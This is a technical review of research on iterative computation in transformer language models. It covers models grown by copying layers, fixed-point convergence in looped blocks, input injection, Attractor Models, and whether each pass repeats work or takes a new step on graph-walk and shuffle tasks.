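In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017), Jastrzębski and colleagues took up Greff and colleagues' idea that successive layers refine an estimate. For language models, this idea became the hypothesis that each layer moves the state a little closer to a good prediction of the next token. Lad and colleagues contrast this hypothesis with the view that models consist of circuits, each specialised for a different job.

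Iterative inference in this sense is a weaker claim than iterative computation. Each layer might improve the prediction by using different knowledge, without repeating the computation of earlier layers. A logit lens would show steady progress whether or not the layers repeat the same computation.

Robustness can also be explained without refinement. In 2016, Veit and colleagues proposed that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower networks. Information can pass through a layer or go around it, so a stack of n layers contains 2^n routes from input to output. Deleting one layer blocks only half of them. Lad and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which several routes contribute to the same prediction and can make up for one another.

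They also propose that inference in a language model has four stages. The first layers combine pieces of words and names, and the next build features such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. Layers from about the midpoint turn these features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers suppress the unlikely ones. In support of this, a simple classifier identified word senses most accurately from the middle layers. Neurons that promote particular tokens began to appear around the midpoint and were most common about 85 per cent of the way through.

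The boundaries between these stages are approximate, and one layer can take part in several. But if the stages are roughly right, the same operation can't repeat through the entire stack, so any iteration would have to happen within a stage. The last stage is a plausible place for it, because repeating late layers made the models' predictions more confident, as we would expect if those layers sharpen predictions.

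### Models grown by copying their own layers

Developers can give an ordinary transformer a repetitive structure by initializing new layers as copies of existing ones. *From Growing to Looping* studies a method that starts training with a shallow model and repeatedly adds four layers by duplicating existing ones in the middle. The copies have separate weights, so later training can make them differ. The finished model runs every layer once, like any ordinary transformer. The better of two versions, called LIDAS, copies the layers at the exact middle of the stack.

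The table compares models of the same width, all 24 layers deep and trained on the same number of tokens. "Reasoning primitives" are simple tasks such as copying words from a list or following assignments to find p when k = 5, m = k and p = m.

| Model | Separate layers | Facts from memory | Mathematical word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
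| Grown (LIDAS) | 24 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |
| Four layers, run six times | 4 | 15.1 | 3.4 | 33.8 |
| Middle four of 12 layers, run four times | 12 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |

The grown model has the same number of parameters as the ordinary one and used about 80 per cent as much training compute, but it did much better on the reasoning primitives. The looped models have fewer parameters, which is probably why they recall facts less well.

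The grown model resembles the looped ones internally. In all of them, the residual stream grows more slowly with depth than in the ordinary model, and late layers change the prediction more. The relative size of the attention updates also rises and falls in a cycle of four layers. To test which earlier layers each layer depends on, Kapl and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and measured how much the later layer's update changed. In each group of four, one layer depended directly on most of the layers before it, and they describe this as an aggregation layer.

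A four-layer cycle is expected in a model that runs the same four layers repeatedly. It is more informative in the grown model, whose layers started as copies, because training could have erased it. The copies evidently stayed somewhat alike, and the grown model was better at reasoning. The ordinary model, whose layers didn't start as copies, showed no four-layer cycle. These results are evidence that repetition can survive in separate weights, but not that it arises there on its own. The ordinary model might still iterate in a different or less regular cycle, which this comparison wouldn't detect.

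The grown models also benefited from looping, even though they had not been trained to loop. Repeating a middle block of four layers improved their accuracy on a word-copying task by up to a factor of two. The first extra run gave the largest improvement, a second usually brought the score to its peak, and further runs often lowered it. Repetition rarely helped the ordinary model. Kapl and colleagues also trained both models to repeat a block during the last phase of training, which included more mathematical text. The grown model then scored 17.4 on GSM8K, compared with 13.3 after the same training without repetition. The ordinary model scored 12.6, compared with 10.6.

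Ordinary transformer training doesn't specifically push separate layers towards the same weights, and an experiment by Kapl and colleagues suggests that this matters. They fine-tuned looped models on variable assignments, either keeping the weights shared across loops or letting each loop's copy change separately. The models with separate copies did consistently worse, even though the copies could have stayed identical.

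### Whether later layers take new steps

Csordás and colleagues tested directly whether language models build later results on earlier ones, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B and school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Apart from a few at the top, the second-half layers also barely affected the processing of later tokens, but they were just as important as the first-half layers for predicting the current token. Predictions read out with the logit lens began to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where the influence on later layers dropped.

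The second half of the model therefore seems to refine its prediction through many largely independent adjustments. This resembles the stored corrections in the square-root example more than Newton's rule, because the later updates hardly depend on the earlier ones. However, Kim and Lim found strong interactions between neighbouring layers in Pythia-6.9B, so the independence is probably a matter of degree and may differ between models.

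Csordás and colleagues also examined whether harder problems use more of the stack. If e_l is the effect of layer l on later tokens, their depth score is

d = Σ l × e_l / Σ e_l

which is the average layer number, weighted by effect. A model that needs later layers for longer calculations should have a higher score on harder problems. But the score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. In a simple arithmetic example, all the numbers in the expression stayed important until about the middle of the model and then stopped mattering. A step-by-step calculation would have used some of them later than others.

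In another experiment, researchers trained a linear map for each pair of layers to predict the state of Qwen2.5-14B from that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a separately trained model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers. This agrees with the stretching of belief propagation in small transformers, though this evidence also comes from comparing states.

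These experiments are stronger evidence against long chains of steps than against short ones. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 problems at each level of difficulty, and one extra step might barely change an average over 80 layers. The number of facts in a question is also a poor measure of the depth needed if the model guesses or has memorised the answer.

Pre-norm may be part of the reason the late layers are weak. It lets the residual stream keep growing, while all layers begin training with updates of similar length. If the updates are perpendicular, as in the earlier example of a growing state, layer 64's update is only about a quarter as large, relative to the stream, as layer 4's. Training could compensate by enlarging the later weights, but most developers use weight decay, which discourages large weights. In 2025, Sun, Song and colleagues called the weak contribution of later layers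 the curse of depth.

This effect is gradual, so it doesn't by itself explain why the updates in Llama shrink sharply near the middle. It is also avoidable. In 2026, Kapl and colleagues found higher depth scores in their grown and looped models than in their ordinary one.

The training data also seem to matter. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics exercises, even ordinary transformers used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a type of Universal Transformer. They trained one version of each architecture to predict only the answers and another to predict the questions too. The figures are accuracies on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

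| Model | Predicts questions and answers | Predicts answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41 | 48 |
| MoEUT | 36 | 63 |

Csordás and colleagues suggest that trying to predict the numbers in a made-up exercise, which no model can do reliably, uses up capacity that could go towards the calculation. General text also contains much that is unpredictable, which might be why models trained on it make less use of their depth. This explanation is tentative because the researchers examined the use of depth in only four examples. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the exercises didn't produce the same change in most examples.

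### When the second step comes too late

There is better evidence that language models can take two steps in order. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a set of 82,020 questions that combine two facts, such as "Who was the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" A model that works in steps has to find John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions it could answer from only part of the wording.

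Biran and colleagues read the internal states with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into an unrelated prompt and lets the model put its content into words. When the models answered correctly, the intermediate answer (John Lennon) often appeared in the early layers, at the last token of "Imagine". The final answer usually appeared later, at the end of the question. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9. By reading states and blocking attention between the two positions, they found that information passed from the first position to the second mostly in the middle layers.

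They then examined questions that a model got wrong even though it could produce each fact separately. They suggest that the intermediate answer sometimes appears too late, after the layers that store the second fact. The averages only partly support this, since the intermediate answer appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

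In a more direct test, they took the state from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue. This back-patching amounts to adding a loop by hand, because the state goes through the layers in between a second time. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. However, a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and a question counted as a success if any one of them worked. A useful control would be to measure how often inserting a state from an unrelated question also gives the right answer.

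If back-patching works for the reason that Biran and colleagues give, it is evidence of serial computation but not of a shared operation. Both steps look up a fact about a person or a work, so a model could use the same operation for both. Under their explanation, however, the second lookup depends on which facts the later layers store. A looped model doesn't have this limitation, since each pass can use all the facts stored in the repeated block.

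A model that combines facts in its first half and refines its prediction in the second could produce both Biran and colleagues' results and the seemingly conflicting depth scores, which didn't rise when questions combined more facts. In all six models that Biran and colleagues tested, the final answer first appeared, on average, at about the midpoint or earlier. In Llama 3 70B, it appeared fewer than four layers after the intermediate answer, so the extra step would hardly change an average over 80 layers.

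## Does a looped block settle down as it repeats?

A looped block usually settles down. In three of the four main looped language models that Blayney and colleagues studied, the state almost stops changing from one pass to the next, and the exception is Ouro. Input injection seems to be the main reason, because it gives the state somewhere to settle that depends on the text. A loop that settles can run for more passes than it did in training without harm, but the extra passes add little, and the answer it settles on may be wrong.

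### The simplest loop that settles

Suppose the state is a single number x, the injected input is a number e, and every pass computes

x' = a x + b e

with constant a and b. A fixed point x* satisfies x* = a x* + b e, so x* = b e / (1 − a). Subtracting x* from both sides of the update gives

x' − x* = a (x − x*)

Each pass therefore multiplies the distance to the fixed point by a. With a = 0.48, eight passes shrink that distance to 0.48⁸, or about 0.3 per cent, of its original size. The starting value has almost no influence by then, but e still determines where the state ends up. With a = 1, each pass adds b e, so the state grows without limit unless b e is zero, and two runs that start 5 apart stay 5 apart. With a = −0.48, the state jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other as it approaches, and with a = −1 it jumps back and forth forever.

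In a real model the state has thousands of entries, and a and b become matrices A and B. Like a, each eigenvalue of A is a scaling factor, but it applies only along a particular direction. Complex eigenvalues add a rotation, so the state can spiral. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and the state converges from every starting point exactly when ρ(A) is below 1.

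The distance does not have to shrink on every pass. If A has the rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), its spectral radius is 0.5, but an initial error of (0, 1) grows to (10, 0.5) after one pass and does not drop below 0.1 until the twelfth.

Near a fixed point, a transformer block behaves almost like a linear map. The matrix of that map is the Jacobian, which describes how a small change in each entry of the state affects each entry of the result. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) stresses that a fixed point can exist without the loop ever reaching it. For example, the rule that replaces x with 2/x leaves √2 unchanged, but starting from 1, it alternates between 2 and 1 forever, because its slope at √2 is −1. Damping can fix this. If each pass gives weight β to the new value and 1 − β to the old one, an eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian becomes 1 − β + βλ. With β = 0.5, the slope of −1 becomes 0, and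 the rule becomes (x + 2/x)/2, which is Newton's method for finding √2.

### A separate fixed point for each layer

When a block with several layers settles, the state can still change from layer to layer, as long as it follows the same cycle on every pass. Suppose the first layer adds 3 and the second halves the result. If the state starts at 0, then on successive passes the state after the first layer is 3, 4.5, 5.25 and approaches 6, while the state after the second is 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and approaches 3. Blayney and colleagues prove that, in general, once the state entering the block repeats exactly, the state after each layer must repeat too, so the residual stream follows a closed cycle with one fixed point per layer.

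To look for such cycles, they ran the models for 128 passes on 256 GSM8K questions. For each layer l and pass r they measured

‖h(l, r) − h(l, 128)‖

which is the distance from the current state to the same layer's state at pass 128. This distance has to reach zero at pass 128 in any model, so the evidence lies in how early it falls. In Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and the 770-million-parameter Parcae, it fell within a few passes and stayed low. In Ouro, the state kept drifting.

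Ouro's steps did become small, but its state kept drifting, so small steps don't prove convergence. For example, if the nth step has length 1/n and all steps point the same way, the state still travels about 0.69 between passes 128 and 256, and another 0.69 between passes 256 and 512. Ouro was trained with only four passes, so most of its drift happened far outside its training conditions. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Parcae was trained with an average of eight passes and stayed settled for 128.

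When the states settle, the attention patterns have to settle too. A layer computes its attention scores with the same query and key weights at every pass, so the scores can change only if the layer's input X changes. Blayney and colleagues derive a limit on the change in the attention pattern S, which with the best known constant for softmax becomes

‖S(t) − S(t−1)‖ ≤ (B κ / √d) ‖X(t) − X(t−1)‖

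Here B is the largest size that X can have, κ is the size of the product of the query and key matrices, and d is the number of dimensions in an attention head. If B κ / √d is large, attention could shift noticeably even when the state is barely changing, but the shifts must shrink to zero as the state converges. Steady attention doesn't imply that the state is converging. Ouro's attention patterns were very similar over the first eight passes and changed later, but its state never settled.

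### How input injection stabilises a loop

Blayney and colleagues explain these differences using Parcae's update rule, A x + B e + R(x, e), where R is the layers' contribution. Without input injection, the residual stream carries the old state over in full, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius, ρ(A), is exactly 1. With the usual kind of injection, A is the half of the learned mixing matrix that acts on the old state. If its entries start as random numbers with a standard deviation below 1/√D, where D is the length of the state vector, ρ(A) will almost certainly start below 1 in a wide model. Under the common Xavier initialisation, it would start at about 0.82.

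Training could have pushed the radius back up, but Blayney and colleagues found that it stayed well below 1 in the retrofitted versions of TinyLlama (0.45), Llama (0.48) and OLMo-2 (0.52). Huginn's was 0.24, but they warn that the formula doesn't hold for Huginn or Ouro, because both models also normalise the residual stream itself.

Even where the formula holds, these numbers don't account for R. Newton's rule, written as x + f(x), has a = 1 and still converges, because f always pushes the guess back towards the root. A strong enough R could also destabilise a loop whose A is small. The Jacobian of the whole block covers both A and R. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that estimates this Jacobian's spectral radius at randomly chosen passes and penalises large values.

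Blayney and colleagues also compared designs in their untrained 12-layer models, using five random seeds for each. No design was stable without input injection. With injection, most designs settled, including pre-norm, although some 16-layer pre-norm models oscillated. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable even with injection. Ouro doesn't use injection, so its drift is what one would expect from these results, but tests on untrained models can't show what training might have corrected.

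In a further experiment, researchers trained versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae with A replaced by a single number ρ, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 1, the residual stream kept growing and perplexity rose once the model ran for more passes than in training. The versions with smaller ρ stayed steady up to 128 passes. Since little else differed between the models, this is the best evidence that a loop's instability comes from the carried-over state.

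Injection also makes the settled state depend on the prompt. Without injection, the text enters only through the starting state, so a loop that reaches the same fixed point from every start ends in the same state for every prompt. In the linear case, removing b e gives x* = 0 for every prompt. A loop without injection can avoid this only by having many fixed points or by stopping before it has settled.

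### Turning steps, orbits and sliders

The path to a fixed point is often curved. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* examines a 12-layer model of GPT-2's size with three separate loops: layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank quickly over the first 5 to 10 passes. Late in training, the cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, which means each step pointed roughly 50 to 60 degrees away from the one before. That angle would be zero if the state moved straight towards its fixed point, and about 90 degrees if the steps were unrelated, given how large the space is. The shrinking steps and the steady turning fit a spiral. The state also moved much further between loops than within them, which is the difference in scale that the paper's title refers to.

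The same paper proposes stopping a loop when the difference between two successive steps falls below a threshold twice in a row. Raising this threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and barely changed perplexity, whereas a rule based on the length of the steps reduced quality at high thresholds. The new rule's advantage may come partly from requiring the difference to fall below the threshold twice. When two steps of equal length are 50 to 60 degrees apart, their difference is 0.84 to 1 times as long as either step, so the two rules measure nearly the same quantity.

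Some paths never reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues saw that the states of some tokens in Huginn, such as the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, circled in what they call orbits. Other states, which they call sliders, drifted steadily in one direction. They suggest the model could use sliders to count passes, but they didn't test this. They also found that tokens settle at different speeds. In a question that asked for something unsafe, the key words took the longest to settle.

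Blayney and colleagues counted these cases on the GSM8K test set. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question), about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. This rose to 0.14 per cent with the long prompt from Huginn's developers, which describes a thoughtful assistant. It rose to only 0.05 per cent with padding of the same length, so the prompt's content seems to matter as well as its length. The retrofitted Llama had almost no such tokens.

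These counts depend on a generous definition of "settled". A token counts as settled if its state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to its final state for 90 per cent of the passes. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so a small orbit would be counted as a fixed point. Large orbits are rare, but the counts may understate how common small ones are.

### Attractor Models: solving for the fixed point

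If a loop is going to settle anyway, a model could calculate the settled state directly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, build language models on this idea and call them Attractor Models. An ordinary stack of layers, the backbone, first proposes an output vector y(0). A small block of one or two layers then refines it,

y(t+1) = T(y(t) + y(0))

until another run would change y by less than about 0.03 per cent, or until a limit of 32 or 64 runs. To get there faster, the model uses Anderson acceleration, which estimates the fixed point from the last few states instead of simply running the block again.

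A fixed point also changes training, because the gradient there depends only on the final state, so errors don't have to be traced back through the passes. In the linear example, x* = b e / (1 − a), so a small change in b changes x* by e / (1 − a) times as much, however many passes the loop took to reach x*. The models need no more memory for a longer loop, and they used 25 to 31 per cent less training compute than Parcae.

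The table gives perplexities on held-out web text.

| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad say that the largest Attractor Model outperforms an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on twice as much text. It scores higher on their main set of benchmarks, 26.8 to 25.5, but its perplexity is slightly worse, at 12.09 against 11.95.

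The comparison at equal size also has a weakness. The parameter counts match, but the 770-million-parameter Attractor Model has 37 layers, while the ordinary transformer and Parcae each have 18 layers of the same width. Twice as many distinct layers could account for much of the lead. Once trained, the model also scores nearly as well with no refinement of the backbone's proposal as with it, and it scores best with one refinement step. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization, because the backbone learns to propose a state already close to the fixed point. The loop may have helped during training, but the finished model's scores come mostly from an ordinary stack of layers.

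Results from smaller trained versions, with 60 million parameters, confirm that injection matters. With the proposal injected at every step, 99.7 per cent of tokens converged. Using it only as the starting state reduced that to 12.4 per cent and raised perplexity from 34.05 to 51.92.

The fixed-point method had more mixed results on puzzles. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, the Attractor Model solved 91.4 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus and 93.1 per cent of a set of large mazes. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small looped network for such puzzles, solved none at that size. With 7 million parameters, TRM did better than the Attractor Model, solving 74.7 per cent of the Sudokus and 85.3 per cent of the mazes, compared with 54.3 and 46.7 per cent.

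### Running more passes than in training

Once a state has settled, another pass changes almost nothing, which explains why extra passes do no harm in Huginn and Parcae and why the gains level off. Ouro's state keeps changing, so after the fourth pass the output layer receives states unlike any it was trained on, and scores fall.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that ordinary loop training does not favour settled states. If a model always runs for four passes, a block that reaches the right state at pass 4 and moves away at pass 5 has the same loss as one that stays there. Huginn and Parcae were trained with varying numbers of passes, which penalises such a block. How training draws those numbers also matters. Prairie and colleagues found that one common way of truncating the distribution made Parcae perform worse with both fewer and more passes than usual.

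Solving for the fixed point is supposed to rule out unstable blocks. The factor 1 / (1 − a) in the gradient grows without limit as a approaches 1, which should stop training from crossing into the unstable region. But the two smaller language models are trained with the matrix version of this factor replaced by the identity matrix, which saves compute but also removes the barrier. Something else must keep them stable, perhaps just the fact that they make their predictions from the state where the solver stops.

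A looped model can also use a settled state as its signal to stop. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, train a looped transformer called FPRM that halts when its state stops changing, and find that it uses more passes on harder puzzles. But the model may run longer than it needs to. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), both FPRM and a modified version reach their full accuracy within 20 to 35 passes, and further passes don't improve it.

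Extra passes help most when a problem is longer than those in training. One way to add two binary numbers is to replace them, on each pass, with their sum without carries and the carries moved one place to the left. The pair 7 and 1 becomes 6 and 2, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 8, then 8 and 0, where it stays. Adding 127 and 1 takes eight passes instead of four. A loop that had learned this rule could handle longer sums just by running until the pair stopped changing.

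Training doesn't reliably find such a rule. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compares repeated training runs on binary addition. Some looped models stayed accurate on numbers far longer than those in training, while others failed on numbers only slightly longer. On the longer numbers, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.087 for models with 20 passes and 0.122 for models whose number of passes matched the input length. It was less than 0.01 for ordinary transformers, which all did badly.

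### Settled on a wrong answer

The addition method also shows how a loop can settle on an error. Any pair with no carries left, such as 9 and 0, is a fixed point. If a mistake in the first pass turns 6 and 2 into 6 and 3, the pair settles on 9 and 0, and further passes won't correct it. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "spurious fixed points" for stable states that give incorrect solutions.

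Injecting the original problem at every pass could help a loop detect such a mistake, but injecting it too strongly can make the result worse. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* varies the strength of input injection in a trained Sudoku solver. At a strength of 0.1, the loop didn't converge. At 0.47, the strength used in training, it reached a stable fixed point on 91 per cent of puzzles. Above 0.7, it converged within a few passes from any starting state, but to a state that no longer solved the puzzle. The model hadn't been trained at that strength, so the failure isn't surprising, but it shows that quickly reaching the same state from many different starts doesn't mean the state is right.

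When the language model Huginn works on GSM8K questions, its state settles for nearly all tokens, yet it answers only about a third of the questions correctly. The fixed point reflects what the block has learned to compute, so the block can settle on a wrong answer.

Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning, but some movement appears to be useful. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reports that FPRM's state alternates from side to side near a solution, and that suppressing this movement before the answer has stabilised makes the model perform worse.

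## Does each pass repeat the same work or take the next step?

Looped models can repeat the same work or take the next step, depending on how they were trained. Small models trained on one step-by-step task advance through it with each pass, though not always by exactly one step. On ordinary text, Ouro behaves more like a whole transformer run four times, improving its answer each time. Experiments on small models suggest that the state entering a pass helps determine what the shared layers do.

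### Redrafting and stepping

Suppose a looped model has to start at one node of a graph, follow eight arrows and name the node where it arrives. If each pass repeats the same work, the model guesses the final node in pass 1 and improves that guess in later passes. If each pass takes the next step, the model's state contains the first node on the path after pass 1, the second after pass 2, and the answer only at the end.

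A model can repeat the same kind of work in each pass and still take the next step. For example, a block's early layers might gather information from other tokens and its late layers turn it into a prediction, with each full pass following a single arrow. Evidence that layers keep the same roles in every pass therefore doesn't rule out stepping. The intermediate results are more informative, because they should differ between redrafting and stepping.

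### A full cycle in every pass

Blayney and colleagues looked for the stages of inference inside looped blocks. One of their measures, the Mixing Score, shows how widely a layer's attention spreads over the text. If token i gives a share a(i, j) of its attention to token j, the score for a text of T tokens is

Mixing Score = average over i = 2, …, T of H(i) / log i

H(i) = − Σ a(i, j) log a(i, j)

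Here H(i) is the entropy of token i's attention, and log i is its maximum, since token i can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The fourth token scores 0 if all its attention is on one token, 0.5 if it is split equally between two, and 1 if it is split equally among all four. A layer's score is the average over its attention heads and over 256 mathematics problems with their solutions.

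In most of the models, the score rose and fell in the same pattern on every pass. To see whether this pattern resembles an ordinary transformer's, Blayney and colleagues joined the scores of the prelude, one pass and the coda into a profile and correlated it with an ordinary model's. They used Llama 3.2 1B as the ordinary model for every looped model except Parcae, which they compared with a one-pass version of itself.

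| Looped model | Average correlation | Layers in the profile | Layers outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.89 | 14 | 8 |
| Parcae, 770 million | 0.81 | 18 | 12 |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 0.47 | 24 | 0 |
| Huginn | −0.24 | 8 | 4 |

The two highest correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because more than half of each profile comes from layers outside the loop, and the retrofitted model took its layers from the model it is compared with. Its result shows that the middle layers kept their roles when further training turned them into a loop. Ouro is a better test of whether a loop develops these stages by itself, because it was trained as a looped model from the start and has no prelude or coda. Its correlation was 0.64 in the first pass but averaged about 0.41 in the other three, so its later passes resemble an ordinary model only loosely.

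The logit lens's accuracy falls and then recovers within each of Ouro's later passes, which also suggests that each pass is a full run. Blayney and colleagues explain that Ouro has no coda to make the final prediction, so every pass ends with a state close to a next-token prediction, and the early layers of the next pass have to convert it back into a form they can process. The larger Ouro goes through this cycle twice per pass, probably because its developers made it by duplicating the smaller model's layers.

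To test whether deep supervision causes Ouro's repeated cycle, Blayney and colleagues trained small models that always ran four passes and had a loss only on the final output. Blocks of 4, 8 and 12 layers all developed a cycle that repeated in each pass. Deep supervision therefore isn't necessary for such a cycle, at least in small models trained on 3.7 billion tokens.

Huginn's profile doesn't resemble that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues examined. They attribute this to Huginn's normalisation of the residual stream in every layer, which prevents a few entries of the state from becoming extremely large. In many ordinary models, these large entries, called massive activations, cause some layers to direct most of their attention to the first token, which lowers those layers' Mixing Score. When Blayney and colleagues removed the massive activations from the retrofitted Llama by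 setting the output of one feed-forward step to zero, its profile stopped resembling the original Llama's. This supports their explanation, although the edit also removed everything else that step contributed.

Huginn doesn't show the usual stages, but it still improves its state over several passes. When a simple classifier was trained on its states to answer easy science questions, accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first 10 passes and then levelled off. The passes therefore seem to revise the same work.

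### Why the later passes look alike

Once a block has reached a fixed point, every further pass is identical, whatever the block did to get there. A model that solves a problem in three passes and then runs for five more will look repetitive over most of its run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that this undermines several common tests. In 50 small looped models, skipping a single pass never changed an answer that had been correct. The models differed greatly in how well they handled longer inputs, but neither skipping passes nor measuring similarity between them predicted which models would do well.

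The retrofitted Llama and Parcae settle within a few passes, so only those early passes can show whether the block was redoing the same work or taking the next step. The steady cycle afterwards mostly results from settling.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured when each part of the answer became correct and stayed correct. In their main task, the model gets a list of shuffles of four or five objects and, at each position, must give the arrangement produced by all the shuffles so far. In the models that learned the task, correct answers spread from the start of the list to the end, advancing a roughly constant number of positions per pass.

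The number of positions the model solved per pass depended on how many passes it had in training. If a list of n shuffles gets n/2 passes, the model has to solve at least two positions per pass to finish.

| Passes in training for n shuffles | Positions per pass needed | Learned speed, four objects | Learned speed, five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
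| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

One pass doesn't have to match one step, even in a model that clearly works in steps. Retraining a model with a different number of passes changed how many positions it solved per pass. A model that had learned to solve one position per pass solved about two when retrained with fewer passes.

Models trained with a number of passes that grew only slowly with the length of the list never became fast enough for long lists. With 32 shuffles and 8 passes, they got 69 per cent of positions right. With 16 passes they got 97 per cent right, as expected at a rate of about two positions per pass, but after 48 passes accuracy had fallen to 78 per cent. The looped models didn't learn a faster method that finishes 32 shuffles in five rounds by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on.

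Zhang and colleagues also replaced the state at one position, partway through a run, with the state from a different input. Later positions that the model had already solved kept their answers, but those it had not yet reached inherited the error. This is good evidence that later steps use the results of earlier ones. But these models all have at most 25 million parameters and were trained on a single task, so the results may not apply to Ouro or Huginn.

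### Eight arrows in eight passes

The graph walk from the start of this section comes from an experiment by Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. They trained a two-layer block on graphs of ten nodes, where each node has exactly one outgoing arrow. The prompt lists the arrows, then gives a starting node and the number of arrows to follow, from one to eight. Some models ran the block eight times and others six. The loss depended only on the answer after the last pass, so training didn't require any particular result from the earlier passes.

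Wu and colleagues then applied the output layer after every pass on walks of eight arrows around a ten-node circle. The table shows the most common reading after each pass, measured in arrows from the start. These positions were calculated from the reported changes between passes, counting back from the correct answer at 8.

| Models | Pass 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
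| Five, trained with 8 passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Two, trained with 8 passes | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One, trained with 8 passes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One, trained with 8 passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Three, trained with 6 passes | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | | |
| One, trained with 6 passes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | | |

The twelve models trained with eight passes differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. Five follow one arrow per pass, and two follow two arrows per pass and then stay at the answer. One follows a single arrow in some passes and two in others. In another, the reading jumps seven places in a single pass. That doesn't look like a walk, but the block may have been following arrows in a form that the output layer couldn't read. The remaining three, which the table leaves out, were irregular or had ties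 for the most common reading. Since each reading pools thousands of inputs, the table doesn't show whether a model treats different inputs differently.

Zhang and colleagues found that their shuffle models never worked faster than training required, but some of the graph models do. The difference may come from the difficulty of each step, since combining two shuffles of five objects requires a large table of results, while following an arrow is a simple lookup. Each of the block's two layers could follow one arrow, as each layer did in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing model. Two arrows per pass would then be a natural speed. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on an easier task, tracking whether a list has an odd or even number of ones. Those models solved at least one to 1.5 positions per pass, even when they had plenty of time.

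### What selects the step

The weights are the same in every pass, so any change in what the block does has to come from the state that enters it. Wu and colleagues tested whether changing that state could control the length of the step. They froze a model that had been trained with six passes and inserted a small linear map J before one extra pass,

h(7) = F(J(h(6)))

where F is the frozen block and h(6) is the state after the sixth pass. J changes each token's vector separately, so it can't look up an arrow elsewhere in the prompt. The block has to do that.

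Without J, the extra pass moved one arrow beyond the answer in 48.2 per cent of cases. A map trained to produce this step raised the figure to 99.6 per cent on new graphs, and another map made the same block move two arrows in 98.2 per cent of cases. By the eighth extra pass, however, accuracy had fallen to about 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten nodes.

Wu and colleagues then investigated how the state controls the block. An attention head has a pattern, which sets how much it takes from each token, and values, which are the information it takes. Suppose one graph has an arrow from C to D, and another has arrows from A to B and from C to E. A run at node A of the second graph should answer B. If its attention pattern is replaced with the pattern from a run at node C of the first graph, it should answer E, because the pattern now selects C's arrow but the values still come from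 the second graph. The models answered E in 77.8 per cent of such cases.

Exchanging attention patterns between runs also changed the length of the step. Inserting the second layer's patterns from a two-arrow run into a run that J had set to follow one arrow raised two-arrow answers from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent. The reverse exchange raised one-arrow answers from 0.5 to 78.5 per cent. These figures are averages over three models chosen because their readings advanced at both speeds. The state therefore selects a step largely by changing which positions the model attends to.

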